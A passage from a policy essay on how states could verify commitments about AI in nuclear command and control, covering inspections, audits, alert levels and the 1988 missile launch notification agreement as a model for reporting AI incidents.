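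Unilateral restraint needs no inspectors or negotiations and protects the government that practises it, but it can end without notice. According to Su and colleagues, Sergei Karakaev, the commander of Russia's missile forces, said in December 2024 that replacing a human in the decision to use nuclear weapons was "currently impractical", and stressed that the weapons need constant human attention. If his objection is mainly practical, it will weaken as the technology improves. A binding commitment would at least require a government to withdraw openly or break its word.

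### Declarations that outsiders can partly test

Other governments could partly verify some promises. For example, a state might declare that an officer checks every missile warning against a second sensor before anyone tells the president. It could then let foreign officers watch a crew demonstrate the procedure with simulated data at a training centre. The visitors would see that the crew knew the procedure and had the necessary screens. They could not tell whether the crew followed it in routine operations, but a state that had never trained anyone in the procedure would find the demonstration hard to fake.

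Domestic auditors could learn more than foreign inspectors. Kimball wants independent audits of AI in nuclear operations, and Congress's published investigations of NORAD's false alarms are a precedent. The legislatures of China, Russia and North Korea are unlikely to publish similar investigations. An agreement that relied on national audits would therefore reassure China more than it would the United States.

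Leaks and defectors offer another imperfect way to check compliance. Suppose, for illustration, that outsiders have a 5% chance each year of discovering a hidden automated system. Their chance of discovering it within ten years would be 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. That might deter a government that would gain little from cheating, but it would not satisfy a rival that feared an attack next month.

Alert levels are easier to observe than software. Satellites can sometimes show whether bombers are loaded or mobile missiles have left their bases, although they cannot show how quickly a crew could fire a missile from its silo. An agreement could therefore combine promises about AI, which nobody can fully check, with lower alert levels, which are at least partly visible. If the promises about AI failed, the lower alert levels would still give leaders more time to discover a mistake.

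### What made missile launch notifications work

In 1988 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to give each other at least 24 hours' notice of every launch of a long-range ballistic missile. Each notice includes the planned date, the launch area and the expected impact area. India and Pakistan made a similar agreement in 2005 for ballistic missile tests. These arrangements have lasted through periods of very bad relations. When Russia suspended its participation in New START in 2023, it said it would continue to send launch notifications.

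The American and Soviet arrangement worked largely because each side could already detect the other's launches. Each would know within minutes if the other had launched a missile without notice or from somewhere other than the announced site. It was also clear when the rule applied, since officers rarely need to debate whether a long-range missile has been launched. The messages did not reveal how the missile worked, and they cost almost nothing to send. Both governments benefited, because neither wanted the other to mistake a test for an attack. They could send the messages through centres in Washington and Moscow, which they had agreed in 1987 to set up and which stayed in contact at all hours.

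Notification can still fail inside the government that receives it. In January 1995, Norway launched a research rocket after notifying Russia, but the notice did not reach the Russian radar crews. They reported a possible missile, and aides reportedly activated President Yeltsin's nuclear briefcase. An agreement on AI incidents would have to ensure that messages reached the officers on duty as well as the diplomats.

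Some AI notifications would share the features that made the 1988 agreement workable. A navy could announce an exercise with autonomous submarines, and others could observe at least part of it. A government could also report that a software fault had caused an alert and that its forces were standing down. If the false warning had sent bomber crews to their aircraft, the other side could check the report against what the bombers did next. A notice that a warning centre had installed a new AI program would be much less useful, because foreign governments could not see the program or any change in the forces it served.
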